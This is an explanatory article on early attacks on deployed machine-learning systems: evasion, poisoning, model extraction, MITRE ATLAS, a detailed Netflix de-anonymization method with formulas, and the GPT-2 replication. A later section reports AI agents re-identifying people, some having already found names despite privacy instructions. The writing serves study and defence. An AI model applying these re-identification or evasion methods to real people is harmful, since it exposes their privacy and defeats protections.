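# Early attacks on deployed machine learning systems: documented cases, 2006 to about 2021

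## What counts as an attack on a machine learning system

A machine learning system is software that derives its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them. A spam filter, for example, learns what makes an email spam from thousands or millions of examples. Antivirus products, face recognition logins and translation services also work this way. People have found ways to deceive such systems, copy them, corrupt what they learn, slow them down, or recover private data from them. The early documented cases date from 2006 to about 2021. Criminals carried out some of them, researchers and companies' own testers carried out more, and a few of the best-known cases did not involve a model in use.

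### How a deployed model reaches a decision

To build a malware scanner, for example, a developer gathers training data: many program files, each labeled malicious or benign. Software turns each file into a feature vector, a list of numbers that may record the file's size, the functions it calls or the text inside it. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, puts their number at from a few to hundreds of billions.

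In *SoK*, a 2018 survey of the field, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues write the model as h<sub>θ</sub>(x), where x is the feature vector and θ is the set of parameters. Training searches for values of θ that make the loss small. The loss is a number that grows with the gap between the model's outputs and the correct labels. The developer then tests the model on files that were not in the training data. Once the model is in use, its parameters usually stay fixed, but some systems keep adjusting them with whatever users send in, which gives outsiders a way to influence the model.

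The scanner gives each new file a score, say 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blocks the file if the score is above a threshold the vendor has chosen, say 0.80. A model that assigns inputs to classes in this way is called a classifier. A lower threshold catches more malware but also blocks more harmless programs. To get a malicious file past the scanner, an attacker doesn't have to make it look harmless and only needs to lower its score to 0.79.

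The decision then leads to an action, but other parts of the system can intervene. In Lohn's example, a car's vision model mistakes a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. The car may still stop if its laser or radar detects crossing traffic, or if a human driver overrides it. Claims that an attack fooled the model and that it caused an accident therefore need separate evidence.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

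Computer security specialists sort harms by which of three properties an attacker breaks: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (outputs stay correct) or availability (the service keeps running). Papernot and colleagues apply this scheme to machine learning. Confidentiality covers the model's structure and parameters, which may be valuable intellectual property, and the data behind the model. An attacker breaks integrity by inducing outputs the attacker chooses, and breaks availability by keeping legitimate users from getting meaningful outputs or using the system.

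| Property | Kind of attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Membership inference | An outsider works out that a certain patient's record was in the training data of a diagnostic model. |
| Confidentiality | Model inversion | Someone starts from a name and reconstructs the face that a recognition system links to it. |
| Confidentiality | Model extraction | A competitor queries a paid service many times and builds a copy from the answers. |
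| Integrity | Evasion | A malware author alters a file until the scanner lets it through. |
| Integrity | Poisoning | A spammer slips misleading examples into the data from which a filter learns. |
| Availability | Sponge example | A user submits a text designed to make a translation model use as much time or energy as possible. |

The confidentiality attacks in the table need only answers to queries. Membership inference works because a model often gives higher confidence scores to records from its training data than to similar records from elsewhere, so an unusually high score suggests that the person was in the dataset. In model inversion, the attacker starts with a random image and keeps the small changes that raise the score for the chosen name. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which online workers used a face reconstructed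 this way to pick the right person out of a line-up with 95% accuracy. It also cites an extraction experiment in which researchers recovered a credit-risk model on the commercial platform BigML with 1,150 queries, within ten minutes.

Two related practices have separate names. Model replication means training an equivalent model from published descriptions and similar data, without querying the original. De-anonymization means linking an unnamed record to the person it describes by using auxiliary information, which is whatever the attacker already knows about that person. It requires a dataset but no model.

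Evasion exploits the imperfections that remain after training. In the notation above, the attacker looks for the smallest change r for which h(x + r) = l, where l is the attacker's target class. Lohn tried this on a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University. A common image classifier rated it a castle with 85.8% confidence. After a series of pixel changes that a person would hardly notice, the classifier rated it a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. No version of the attack took more than 20 lines of code. Malware authors work under a tighter constraint, because the altered file still has to run. Papernot and colleagues note that in such cases changing a limited set of features is easier than changing all of them slightly.

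Poisoning happens earlier, in the training data. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that sets doses of the anticoagulant warfarin. Adding malicious samples at a rate of 8% changed the dose by 75% for half of the patients. Papernot and colleagues report a theoretical limit from Kearns and a co-author. If an attacker can modify a share β of the training data, no learning algorithm can achieve an error rate of ε unless β ≤ ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 10%, β can be at most 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. Real attackers may need to modify less or more than this, depending on the model and how well they choose their samples.

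### Where the properties overlap

The table's categories overlap, mainly because of poisoning. Suppose someone feeds a spam filter misleading examples until it blocks nearly all legitimate mail. Its outputs are wrong, so integrity has failed. The filter is also useless and its owner will probably switch it off, so availability has failed too. Siva Kumar and colleagues write that indiscriminate poisoning aims at an effect like denial of service, the classic attack on availability, but they still classify it under integrity.

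Papernot and colleagues explain that availability is "ill defined" for a model in isolation. A model is a function that returns some output for any valid input, though the service around it can become unavailable. They add that attackers use much the same means against integrity and availability. Lohn adds that poisoning and evasion can also serve attacks on confidentiality.

The definitions also differ slightly. Siva Kumar and colleagues define integrity as the assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. Read literally, this excludes evasion, which leaves the model unchanged, yet they list evasion as an integrity attack. The survey by Papernot and colleagues avoids this problem by defining integrity in terms of the model's outputs. In doubtful cases, it helps to classify an attack by its result rather than its technique. Wrong answers suggest an integrity attack and a lost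 service suggests an availability attack, though some cases belong under both.

### What the attacker has to work with

The difficulty of these attacks depends on the attacker's access. An attacker is in the strongest position against a finished model when they have the model file, with its architecture and parameters. Security researchers call this white-box access. The attacker can then calculate which changes to an input will move the score most, without sending the owner any queries. Lohn had an exact copy of the classifier for the Healy Hall picture. Outsiders can sometimes get this access too. Companies compress models and install them on smartphones, as Papernot and colleagues point out, and a skilled person may recover the parameters from the device.

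Without the file (black-box access), the attacker has to learn from the system's outputs. If the service returns scores, the attacker can check after every change whether the score went up or down. The search takes longer if the service returns only decisions, such as "blocked" or "not blocked", because these show only which side of the threshold the input fell on. Either way, the attacker can train a surrogate model, an imitation of the target, and use it to develop inputs offline. This works because inputs that fool one model often fool another built for the same task. Lohn expected the doctored photograph to also mislead other classifiers, but thought it would be harder, without a copy of the model, to make them label it "triceratops" in particular.

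Papernot and colleagues rank an attacker's access to the training process from weak to strong: reading the training data, which may be enough to build a surrogate model; inserting new examples; modifying existing ones; and tampering with the learning algorithm. Inserting examples can be the easiest of these in practice, because an attacker needs only an ordinary account when a system learns from its users.

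Siva Kumar and colleagues list eleven kinds of deliberate attack on machine learning systems. In seven of them, the attacker violates no access rule in the traditional technical sense and sends a query or contributes data just as a customer would. The definition of an attack therefore cannot require a break-in. The labels "white-box" and "black-box" are also loose. Siva Kumar and colleagues call an attacker white-box if they know the learning algorithm or can read the source code, even if they don't have the model's parameters.

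### How the cases came to be collected

Siva Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft and Harvard, drew up their list because practitioners could no longer keep up with the literature on adversarial failures, which had grown by more than 200 papers in two years. Alongside the eleven intentional failures, they listed six unintentional ones, such as an image recognition system that performs badly in fog. These are not attacks because they involve no adversary. For each intentional failure, they noted the property at stake, the knowledge the attacker needs, and whether the attacker oversteps any authorisation. They revised the scheme after trials with teams inside Microsoft and 23 external partners, and Microsoft built it into its software development process. Most of the examples came from research papers, however, so the list mainly covers failures that could happen rather than ones that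 had happened.

The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix came closer to such a record. Microsoft and MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that conducts research for the government, released it for security analysts in October 2020 with eleven partners, including Bosch, IBM, Nvidia and Airbus. The matrix borrowed its layout from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional network intrusions, which lists intruders' aims (tactics) and the means of achieving them (techniques). Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported that 25 of the 28 businesses the company surveyed lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. In Microsoft's experience, attackers who steal a model usually go on to use the copy for evasion, so a single case can involve a breach of confidentiality followed by a breach of integrity.

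The matrix came with case studies. An early version of MITRE's *Case Studies Page* described them as "real world attacks on production ML systems" and listed four selection criteria: a range of attacks, attackers, technical set-ups and uses. The attackers included everyone from average users to fully equipped red teams, which test a system by attacking it with its owner's consent. The page therefore covered both exercises by Microsoft's red team and the corruption of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, by Twitter users. Because the cases were chosen for variety, the share of each type on the page does not show how often that type occurs.

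In a later version, MITRE set conditions for new submissions. The attack had to compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability and target a commercial system in production. The contributor needed permission to share the information and had to practise responsible disclosure. The conditions did not require hostile intent or damage. Some existing entries fit these conditions poorly. In one, two researchers rebuilt OpenAI's language model GPT-2 from public documentation without attacking a commercial service. In the entry on the face recognition company Clearview AI, an outsider entered a misconfigured code repository, and MITRE noted that the case involved no adversarial machine learning techniques.

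The present name, ATLAS, stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. MITRE (2021) dates the official launch of the ATLAS website to June 2021, with 13 case studies in the first data release. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry for security staff, describes this as a relaunch of the Threat Matrix, and the data file of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) still gives its creation date as 23 October 2020. Cunningham (2026) lists new case studies among the catalogue's latest additions.

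ATLAS labels each case as an incident, meaning an attack in the wild, or an exercise, meaning a demonstration by researchers or testers. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), a publication from within MITRE, makes a similar distinction between real-world attacks and realistic red-team exercises. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, a repost of the ATLAS record, lists the bypass of the antivirus product Cylance as an exercise. The label is useful but coarse, because an exercise may target a product that thousands of customers use or an internal service that no outsider can reach. ATLAS also grades techniques as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, but a technique's grade doesn't determine the status of any one case.

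### Three tests

Three questions help settle what the labels do not. The most basic is whether the attack targeted a deployed model, meaning one that customers or an organisation relied on. An attack on a laboratory copy fails this test, and so does re-identifying people in a published dataset, however serious the consequences. Poisoning passes only if there is evidence, beyond the presence of suspicious files, that a model in use learned from the corrupted data.

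Whether anyone acted with hostile intent also matters. Researchers who bypass a product and publish their method show that a criminal could do the same, but this isn't evidence that one has. Intent is sometimes hard to establish, particularly when nobody knows who carried out the act, and the question then remains open.

The last question is whether the record contains evidence of harm, meaning that someone lost money, privacy, protection or the use of a service. A wrong output alone is not enough. For example, a scanner that passes malicious files during a test has failed without yet exposing a customer.

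A case that fails one or two of these tests can still be useful. A careful experiment on a live product, with published measurements and a reply from the vendor, may be better evidence of a weakness than a crime that nobody described in detail.

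## Identifying Netflix subscribers in anonymised film ratings, 2006 to 2010

The oldest documented case involved a published dataset, not a deployed model. In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, published several years of its customers' film ratings so that outside researchers could train models on them. Two computer scientists at the University of Texas worked out how to find particular customers in the data. The case concerns the confidentiality of data, while the rebuilding of GPT-2 concerns the confidentiality of a model.

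### What Netflix published

Netflix recommended films using Cinematch, its own system for predicting how many stars out of five a subscriber would give a film. The company thought that methods it had not yet tried might do better, so it announced a contest to predict ratings 10% more accurately than Cinematch (quoted by the blogger glinden, 2006). Bennett (2006) told data scientists about the $1 million prize on 2 October, in *Netflix $1 million prize for improving accuracy of movie recommendations*. Within a week, 9,940 people had entered. The data eventually went to more than 50,000 contestants, according to The Register's *Netflix cancels recommendation contest over privacy* (2010).

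The training data contained 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 subscribers gave to 17,770 films, according to Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize*. The ratings ran from December 1999 to December 2005. Each entry held a subscriber number, a film, a star rating and the date of the rating. Netflix had replaced customers' names with the subscriber numbers and left out addresses and telephone numbers.

Contestants needed individual records rather than average ratings for each film because recommendation systems of this kind predict one person's taste from the choices of people with similar taste. Netflix kept a further set of ratings secret and scored the entries against it.

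Netflix said on the contest's website that the data contained no customer information that should stay private, because only ratings and dates remained. It added that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find themselves reliably, because the data covered less than a tenth of the complete dataset and Netflix had perturbed it by deliberately introducing errors. According to Wikipedia, Netflix deleted some ratings, inserted false ones and changed some dates.

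### How the method works

Narayanan and Shmatikov tested that claim in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008). They assumed an attacker who knows a few films one subscriber has rated, roughly how much the person liked them, and perhaps roughly when the person rated them. The attacker could learn this from a blog or a chat at the office. The attacker then looks for the record that fits this information best and reads the rest of it.

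The method depends on the data being sparse. The average subscriber had rated about 209 of the 17,770 films, so almost 99% of the possible entries were empty. Many people had rated the same few hits, but beyond those their choices rarely coincided. To measure this, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared records entry by entry. Two entries for the same film score 1 if both the stars and the dates agree within a set tolerance, and 0 otherwise. The similarity of two whole records is then

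Sim(r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>) = Σ<sub>i</sub> Sim(r<sub>1i</sub>, r<sub>2i</sub>) / |supp(r<sub>1</sub>) ∪ supp(r<sub>2</sub>)|

where supp(r) is the set of films in record r. In words, it is the number of entries that agree, divided by the number of films that at least one of the two people rated. A dataset is sparse if few records have a close neighbour. Formally, for a similarity threshold t and a small probability δ, a randomly chosen record r must satisfy

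Pr[some other record r′ has Sim(r, r′) > t] ≤ δ

Most Netflix subscribers did not have a similarity score above 0.5 with any other subscriber in the dataset, even when Narayanan and Shmatikov compared only which films people had rated and ignored the star ratings and dates.

A short calculation shows why a few facts are then enough. Suppose every wrong record disagrees with the target's record on at least a share q of the target's entries. The chance that a wrong record agrees on one randomly chosen entry is at most 1 − q, and the chance that it agrees on m of them is at most (1 − q)<sup>m</sup>. With N records in the dataset, the chance that any wrong record passes is at most N(1 − q)<sup>m</sup>. To keep this below a tolerated error p, the attacker needs to know

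m ≥ log(N/p) / log(1/(1 − q))

entries. For N = 480,189, q = 0.5 and p = 0.01, this comes to 26. It is a worst-case figure, and the experiments needed far fewer. The formula also shows how little protection a large crowd offers. Because N appears only inside a logarithm, doubling the number of subscribers would, with these values, add just one film to what the attacker has to know.

This calculation assumes that the attacker's facts are correct to within a small tolerance. People misremember, so the version that Narayanan and Shmatikov ran on the Netflix data gives each record r′ a score that falls gradually as the errors grow:

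Score(r′) = Σ<sub>i</sub> wt(i) × (e<sup>−Δρ/1.5</sup> + e<sup>−Δd/30</sup>), with wt(i) = 1/log|supp(i)|

The sum runs over the films the attacker knows about. For each film, Δρ is the gap in stars between the attacker's information and the record, Δd is the gap in days, and |supp(i)| is the number of subscribers who rated the film. Before weighting, an exact match on stars adds 1 and a gap of one star adds 0.51. A date that is 30 days out adds 0.37. Narayanan and Shmatikov chose the constants 1.5 and 30 by trial, because they gave the best results. (The exponents in their paper lack the minus sign and the absolute value. Read literally, some wrong guesses would then score higher than exact matches, so the formula here includes both.)

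The weight wt(i) makes rare films count for more. In the paper's example, knowing that someone bought an obscure anthology of French horror stories narrows the search much more than knowing that they bought a Harry Potter book.

Some record always comes out on top, even if the person being sought isn't in the data. The last step therefore checks whether the best record stands well clear of the second best:

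eccentricity = (max − max<sub>2</sub>) / σ

Here max and max<sub>2</sub> are the highest and second-highest scores, and σ is the standard deviation of all the scores, a measure of how widely they spread. If the eccentricity is below 1.5, the algorithm reports no match.

### An example with three subscribers

Suppose an attacker knows four of a colleague's ratings and has three records to choose from. The table shows how far each record differs from what the attacker knows and how much each film adds to the score. The logarithms are to base 10. Another base would multiply every score by the same factor and leave the eccentricity unchanged.

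| Known film | People who rated it | Weight | Subscriber A | Subscriber B | Subscriber C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | 100,000 | 0.20 | same stars, 3 days out: 0.38 | same stars, 60 days out: 0.23 | 1 star and 30 days out: 0.18 |
| Popular comedy | 10,000 | 0.25 | 1 star and 3 days out: 0.35 | same stars, 30 days out: 0.34 | not rated: 0 |
| Older drama | 1,000 | 0.33 | same stars, 6 days out: 0.61 | not rated: 0 | 1 star and 30 days out: 0.29 |
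| Obscure documentary | 100 | 0.50 | same stars, 3 days out: 0.95 | not rated: 0 | not rated: 0 |
| Score | | | 2.29 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Subscriber A leads by 2.29 − 0.57 = 1.72. Dividing this lead by the standard deviation of the three scores, 0.84, gives an eccentricity of about 2.1. The algorithm therefore accepts the match, even though the attacker had one rating wrong and none of the dates exactly right. The documentary contributes 0.95 to the score, while the blockbuster contributes only 0.38 despite fitting the record equally well.

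If the attacker knew only the blockbuster and the comedy, subscriber A would still lead, but by 0.17. The standard deviation would be 0.23 and the eccentricity about 0.7, so the algorithm would report no match. The eccentricity can never exceed about 2.1 with three records, however good the match, but it can be far higher with hundreds of thousands.

### What the experiments found

In the main experiments, Narayanan and Shmatikov gave the algorithm a few entries from a subscriber's record, with errors added, and checked whether it found the record.

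| What the attacker knows | Share of records identified |
|---|---|
| 8 ratings, of which 2 may be completely wrong, with dates up to 14 days out | 99% |
| 2 ratings, with dates up to 3 days out | 68% |
| 8 ratings of films outside the 500 most rated, of which 2 may be wrong, without any dates | 84% |

An attacker who could not single out one record could still narrow the search considerably. Narayanan and Shmatikov measured the remaining uncertainty in bits, where each bit represents one halving of the set of possible records. An attacker who knows nothing needs about 19 bits to pick one record out of 480,189. With two ratings and approximate dates, the attacker found no unique match in 32% of cases, but in those cases needed only about 3 more bits, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely records. A little more information can settle the choice. In some of the experiments, knowing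 roughly how many films the person had rated, with an error of up to 50%, more than doubled the chance of success.

Without the rating dates, two films were no longer enough to identify a subscriber, and the attacker did better with less popular films. This was a mild restriction, because 90% of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the 500 most rated, and 80% had rated at least ten.

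In a separate test, Narayanan and Shmatikov used real auxiliary information from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), a public website where people rate films, often under their own names. They used the profiles of only a few dozen users because IMDb's terms of service restrict automated copying. The algorithm matched two of these users to Netflix records, with eccentricities of about 28 and 15. The first match depended mainly on the ratings and the second mainly on the dates. For nearly all the other users, the eccentricity was 2 or less. The two matches are convincing because their eccentricities were far above the threshold of 1.5, which a value just under 2 would also have passed.

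Nobody confirmed that the two Netflix records belonged to the two IMDb users. Narayanan and Shmatikov acknowledged that they could not check, so they wanted a very low rate of false matches. One of the Netflix records contained ratings that the public IMDb profile did not, including some for political documentaries, films about Jesus and two titles with gay themes. The researchers used these ratings to draw conclusions about the person's politics and guess at his religion. Such guesses may be wrong, since people watch films for many reasons, but they can still embarrass or harm someone.

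### Why altering and sampling the data did not help

Netflix had relied on perturbing and sampling the data to protect its customers. To see how much noise the company had added, Narayanan and Shmatikov asked some acquaintances for their rating histories and found two of them in the published data. One history had 1 altered rating out of 306, and the other had 5 out of 229. These figures may be too high, because the subscribers could have changed some ratings themselves after Netflix copied the data. Their algorithm tolerates two completely wrong ratings out of eight, so noise at this level made no practical difference. Narayanan and Shmatikov could not tell how many dates Netflix had changed or how many ratings it had deleted.

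Netflix could have added more noise to hide subscribers' identities, but heavy noise would also have obscured how one person's ratings relate to another's, which contestants had to learn.

Netflix published only a sample of its subscribers' records, which protected the people left out but did little for those included. Narayanan and Shmatikov estimated that the data covered about an eighth of the roughly 4 million subscribers Netflix had at the end of 2005, so an attacker looking for a particular subscriber would usually find nothing. Sampling could protect the included subscribers only if an attacker had to worry that the best match belonged to another subscriber with similar ratings and that the real record was unpublished. To test this, Narayanan and Shmatikov ran the algorithm on a record's details, deleted the record, and ran it again. With high probability, the algorithm found the record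 the first time and correctly reported no match the second time. They also proved that a random sample is very unlikely to be much sparser than the full dataset, so if similar records are rare in the sample, they are also rare among the unpublished records.

The standard protection for published records at the time was k-anonymity. It grew out of an earlier attack in which Latanya Sweeney linked Massachusetts hospital records to a public voter list. The publisher first decides which attributes an outsider could know, such as postcode, sex and date of birth. The publisher then makes these "quasi-identifiers" coarser, for example by giving only the year of birth, until every combination occurs in at least k records. With k = 5, someone who knows all of a patient's quasi-identifiers is left with at least five candidates, but if all the candidates have the same diagnosis, the attacker still learns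 it.

Any of the 17,770 films could be the one a colleague happens to mention, so every film's column is a potential quasi-identifier. To reach k-anonymity with k = 5, Netflix would have had to make each subscriber's record match at least four others across all of these columns. Most subscribers had no one with a similar record, so this would have meant deleting or blurring most of the data. Publishing only the best-known films would also have removed most of the ratings, which were for less popular films. Netflix had not applied k-anonymity for any k above 1.

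Many researchers have since turned to differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result, whatever they already know. The publisher adds random noise to the result through a procedure M. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

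A small ε means that the result would have been almost as likely without that person's data. With ε = 0.1, for example, including their data makes any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

Looking back after a decade, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) welcomed this research in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, arguing that privacy should rest on provable guarantees rather than on the absence of known attacks. They warned that a company can claim to use differential privacy without offering much protection. Scholars typically consider an ε of about 1 acceptable, but other researchers found that Apple's implementation used 16 per day. Since the risk grows with e<sup>ε</sup>, an ε of 16 is worse than an ε of 1 by a factor of e<sup>15</sup>, or more than three million. Differential privacy would also have suited the Netflix contest poorly. It works well for statistics and other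 summaries, but the contestants wanted complete individual records on which to try methods that nobody had thought of yet.

### The second contest, the regulator and the lawsuit

Narayanan and Shmatikov circulated a first draft of their findings two weeks after Netflix released the data. Almost three years later, on 6 August 2009, Netflix announced a second contest. It planned to add demographic data about its customers, the kind of information Sweeney had used, to film ratings like those Narayanan and Shmatikov had used. The first contest ended on 21 September 2009, when a team named BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos received the $1 million.

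On 13 October 2009 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, contacted Netflix about the planned release. On 3 November its staff sent a letter raising the risk of re-identification and the possibility that the release would conflict with what Netflix had told its customers about disclosing their information, which could raise concerns under Section 5 of the FTC Act. These dates come from a later letter in which Mithal (2010), an associate director at the FTC, closed the inquiry. Mithal mistakenly places the Texas research after the end of the first contest; the paper is dated 5 February 2008.

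Subscribers also sued Netflix in December 2009, according to International Business Times' *Netflix competition hit with privacy concerns*. Digital Media Wire reported that the law firm KamberLaw filed the suit as a class action. The plaintiffs alleged that Netflix had broken a federal law against video rental firms publicly sharing their customers' film preferences, according to AP's *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010). One plaintiff was a lesbian mother who had not come out. IAPP's *Netflix Cancels Plans for Second Contest* (2010) reports her complaint that Netflix had violated her privacy by releasing insufficiently anonymised data.

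Netflix cancelled the second contest on 12 March 2010. Hunt, the company's chief product officer, mentioned both the FTC's questions and the lawsuit in a blog post, *Netflix Prize Update* (2010). Netflix had settled the suit and reached an understanding with the FTC. Hunt said publicly only that both agreements involved "certain parameters" for the use of Netflix data in future research, according to The New York Times' *Netflix Cancels Contest Plans and Settles Suit* (2010).

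According to Mithal's letter, which bears the same date, Netflix told the FTC that it would not release a second dataset publicly. It would give such data only to researchers who agreed by contract to limits on its use, and it would add safeguards against re-identification. It also agreed to talk to FTC staff before any release. Mithal stressed that closing the inquiry was not a finding on whether a violation had occurred. The lawsuit ended in a settlement, so the harm that the plaintiffs alleged was never proven in court.

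Three days later, Narayanan and Shmatikov published *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010), in which they regretted the cancellation. They had assumed that Netflix would learn from their results and either limit any second release to customers who had opted in or protect privacy in some other way. One of them had earlier said that the worst possible outcome of privacy studies would be to dampen research.

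### How much the demonstration proved

Two probable matches, which nobody verified, are weak evidence for a claim about 480,000 people. The IMDb users were also atypical because they had published ratings of their own. The large experiments took the attacker's knowledge from the Netflix records themselves, so they show what someone could do with eight ratings and rough dates, but not how often anyone could obtain that information. Rating dates are harder to learn than favourite films, and the success rate drops without dates.

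Narayanan and Shmatikov called the IMDb test a proof of concept and said that it implied nothing about the percentage of IMDb users who could be found. In their view, the relevant question was whether the data could expose any subscribers at all, not whether the average subscriber cares about film ratings. An employer or acquaintance who is curious about one person doesn't need a method that works on everyone, and may already know enough from conversation to find that person's ratings. Exposure also lasts, because once a rating history has been linked to a subscriber's name, any new pseudonym the subscriber uses to discuss the same films becomes easier to trace.

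These replies refute Netflix's assurance that subscribers probably couldn't find even themselves in the data. The two acquaintances are the clearest evidence, since their identities were known from the start. The experiments did not measure how many people were at risk, which depends on how many subscribers had revealed enough about their viewing to someone with a reason to look for them.

The dispute has continued over who has the burden of proof. In their 2019 retrospective, Narayanan and Shmatikov argued that a company that publishes data should have to show that nobody can link it to individuals, rather than critics having to show that someone can. By then, they and other researchers had re-identified people from location data, credit card records, browsing histories and programmers' coding style. The one use they conceded for removing names was within a company, where, combined with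 access controls and audits, it makes employees less tempted to look up people they know.

### De-anonymization with language models

In 2008 an attacker needed skill and time to devise a scoring method, tune it and collect the auxiliary information. Large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to read and write it, can now do much of this work. Several studies from 2026 used them as agents that could run programs or search the web by themselves.

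Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack with AI agents. They drew 1,000 subscribers from the original data and gave each agent between two and eight of a target's ratings. On average, half of the ratings were off by one star, and the dates were off by up to 21 days. The agents had no web access and received only general instructions to compare films, ratings and dates. With eight ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record in 99.0% of cases, about the same as the 2008 algorithm (98.3% to 98.8%, depending on the date tolerance). With two ratings, it found 79.2%, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the algorithm. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 found 53.3% with two ratings, and its results varied widely between samples. These figures are not comparable with the 68% from 2008, because finding someone among 1,000 people is much easier than among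 480,189.

Ko and colleagues also returned to the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They removed histories in which people had searched for their own names, then chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access proposed identities, and the researchers corroborated 10 of them from public sources. Because the researchers picked promising histories, this one-in-four rate is not an estimate of how many AOL users in general could be identified.

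More significantly, attackers no longer need tables of ratings. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues built a system that applies the outline of the Netflix attack to ordinary online posts. A language model extracts identifying details from a person's posts, a search finds similar profiles, and a model picks the likeliest candidate. The system then names that candidate only if its confidence rating is high enough, a check that the 2008 attack made with the eccentricity rule.

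In one test, the system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on the technology forum Hacker News. It found 45.1% of the people at 99% precision, meaning that 99% of the matches it named were right. An adaptation of the Netflix algorithm found 0.1%. That adaptation could use only a list of 332 attributes, such as cities and programming languages, so its poor result reflects the limits of structured data more than those of the original method.

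A test with film discussions on Reddit was closer to the Netflix case. Lermen and colleagues split each of 9,781 users' posts into two parts, one from a general film community and one from specialised communities, and had the system match them. It matched only 2.8% of users at 99% precision and 8.5% at 90% precision. The two parts had an average of 2.5 films in common. Among users with ten or more films in common, the system matched 48.1% at 90% precision.

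All of these tests need people whose identity the researchers already know, which may make the results look better than they would in real attacks. The Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and the researchers then removed the links and other direct identifiers. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who hide their identity may be harder to find. They expect the rate of false matches to be similar in real attacks, but they could not test this on accounts whose owners they did not know.

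In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with identifying details partly removed, and researchers have since tested whether the participants can be identified. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined 24 of the interviews with scientists and linked six to specific publications, which in some cases identified the interviewee. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 and judged nine of their matches correct. Both studies concentrated on scientists who had described their research, and published research is easy to search for. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, verified matches for 43 of the 1,250 interviews, or 3.4%. That rate is a better guide to the average participant's risk, but it is probably too low because nobody knows how many correct identifications the checks missed.

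Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best models named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of them. Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of the interviews where models had identified the person. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample. Instructing the models to respect privacy cut their average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already come across the name in its searches.

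Rewriting the text protects better than masking names, though it removes some content. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes AURA, a system that masks revealing details and has a language model reconstruct the passages around them. AURA allowed fewer re-identifications than any other technique compared, except differentially private methods, and the rewritten interviews kept between 72.0% and 76.1% of their measured usefulness.

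## Rebuilding GPT-2 before its full release, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and published a paper describing it, but withheld the full model because people might misuse it. Six months later two master's students at Brown University released a model of the same size, which they had trained using public information. Withholding GPT-2 could keep such a model out of other people's hands only as long as it was hard to build for someone who knew roughly how it worked.

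### What OpenAI released and what it withheld

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. By repeating this step, it can continue any passage a user types. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The output could stay coherent for a page or more, although the model sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

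OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It therefore released only a small version at first, withholding the training data, the training code and the weights (the trained parameters) of the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account, calls this a staged release.

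| Month in 2019 | Version that OpenAI made public |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million parameters |
| August | 774 million parameters |
| November | 1.5 billion parameters |

OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. Larger versions generally wrote coherent text more reliably, so the company wanted to see how people used a smaller one before it released the next. Meanwhile, it gave four research institutions access to the larger versions, either under a non-commercial agreement or through a secure interface.

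In February OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its GPT-2 results. It hoped only to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. On 22 August, the date given in PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS data, the Brown students became the first to release a model of the withheld size to the public.

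### How the Brown students trained their version

In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe the work of two students with no previous experience in language modelling. The students took most of their code from Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to study machine-written fake news. According to *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), Grover generates complete articles, including the headline, news source, date and list of authors. Its developers had trained it on a similarly large body of text, so the students could keep nearly all of its hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before training.

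They did have to change Grover's training objective to match GPT-2's, which is to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary running text. Training then reduces the loss

L = −(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> ln p(w<sub>i</sub> | w<sub>1</sub>, …, w<sub>i−1</sub>)

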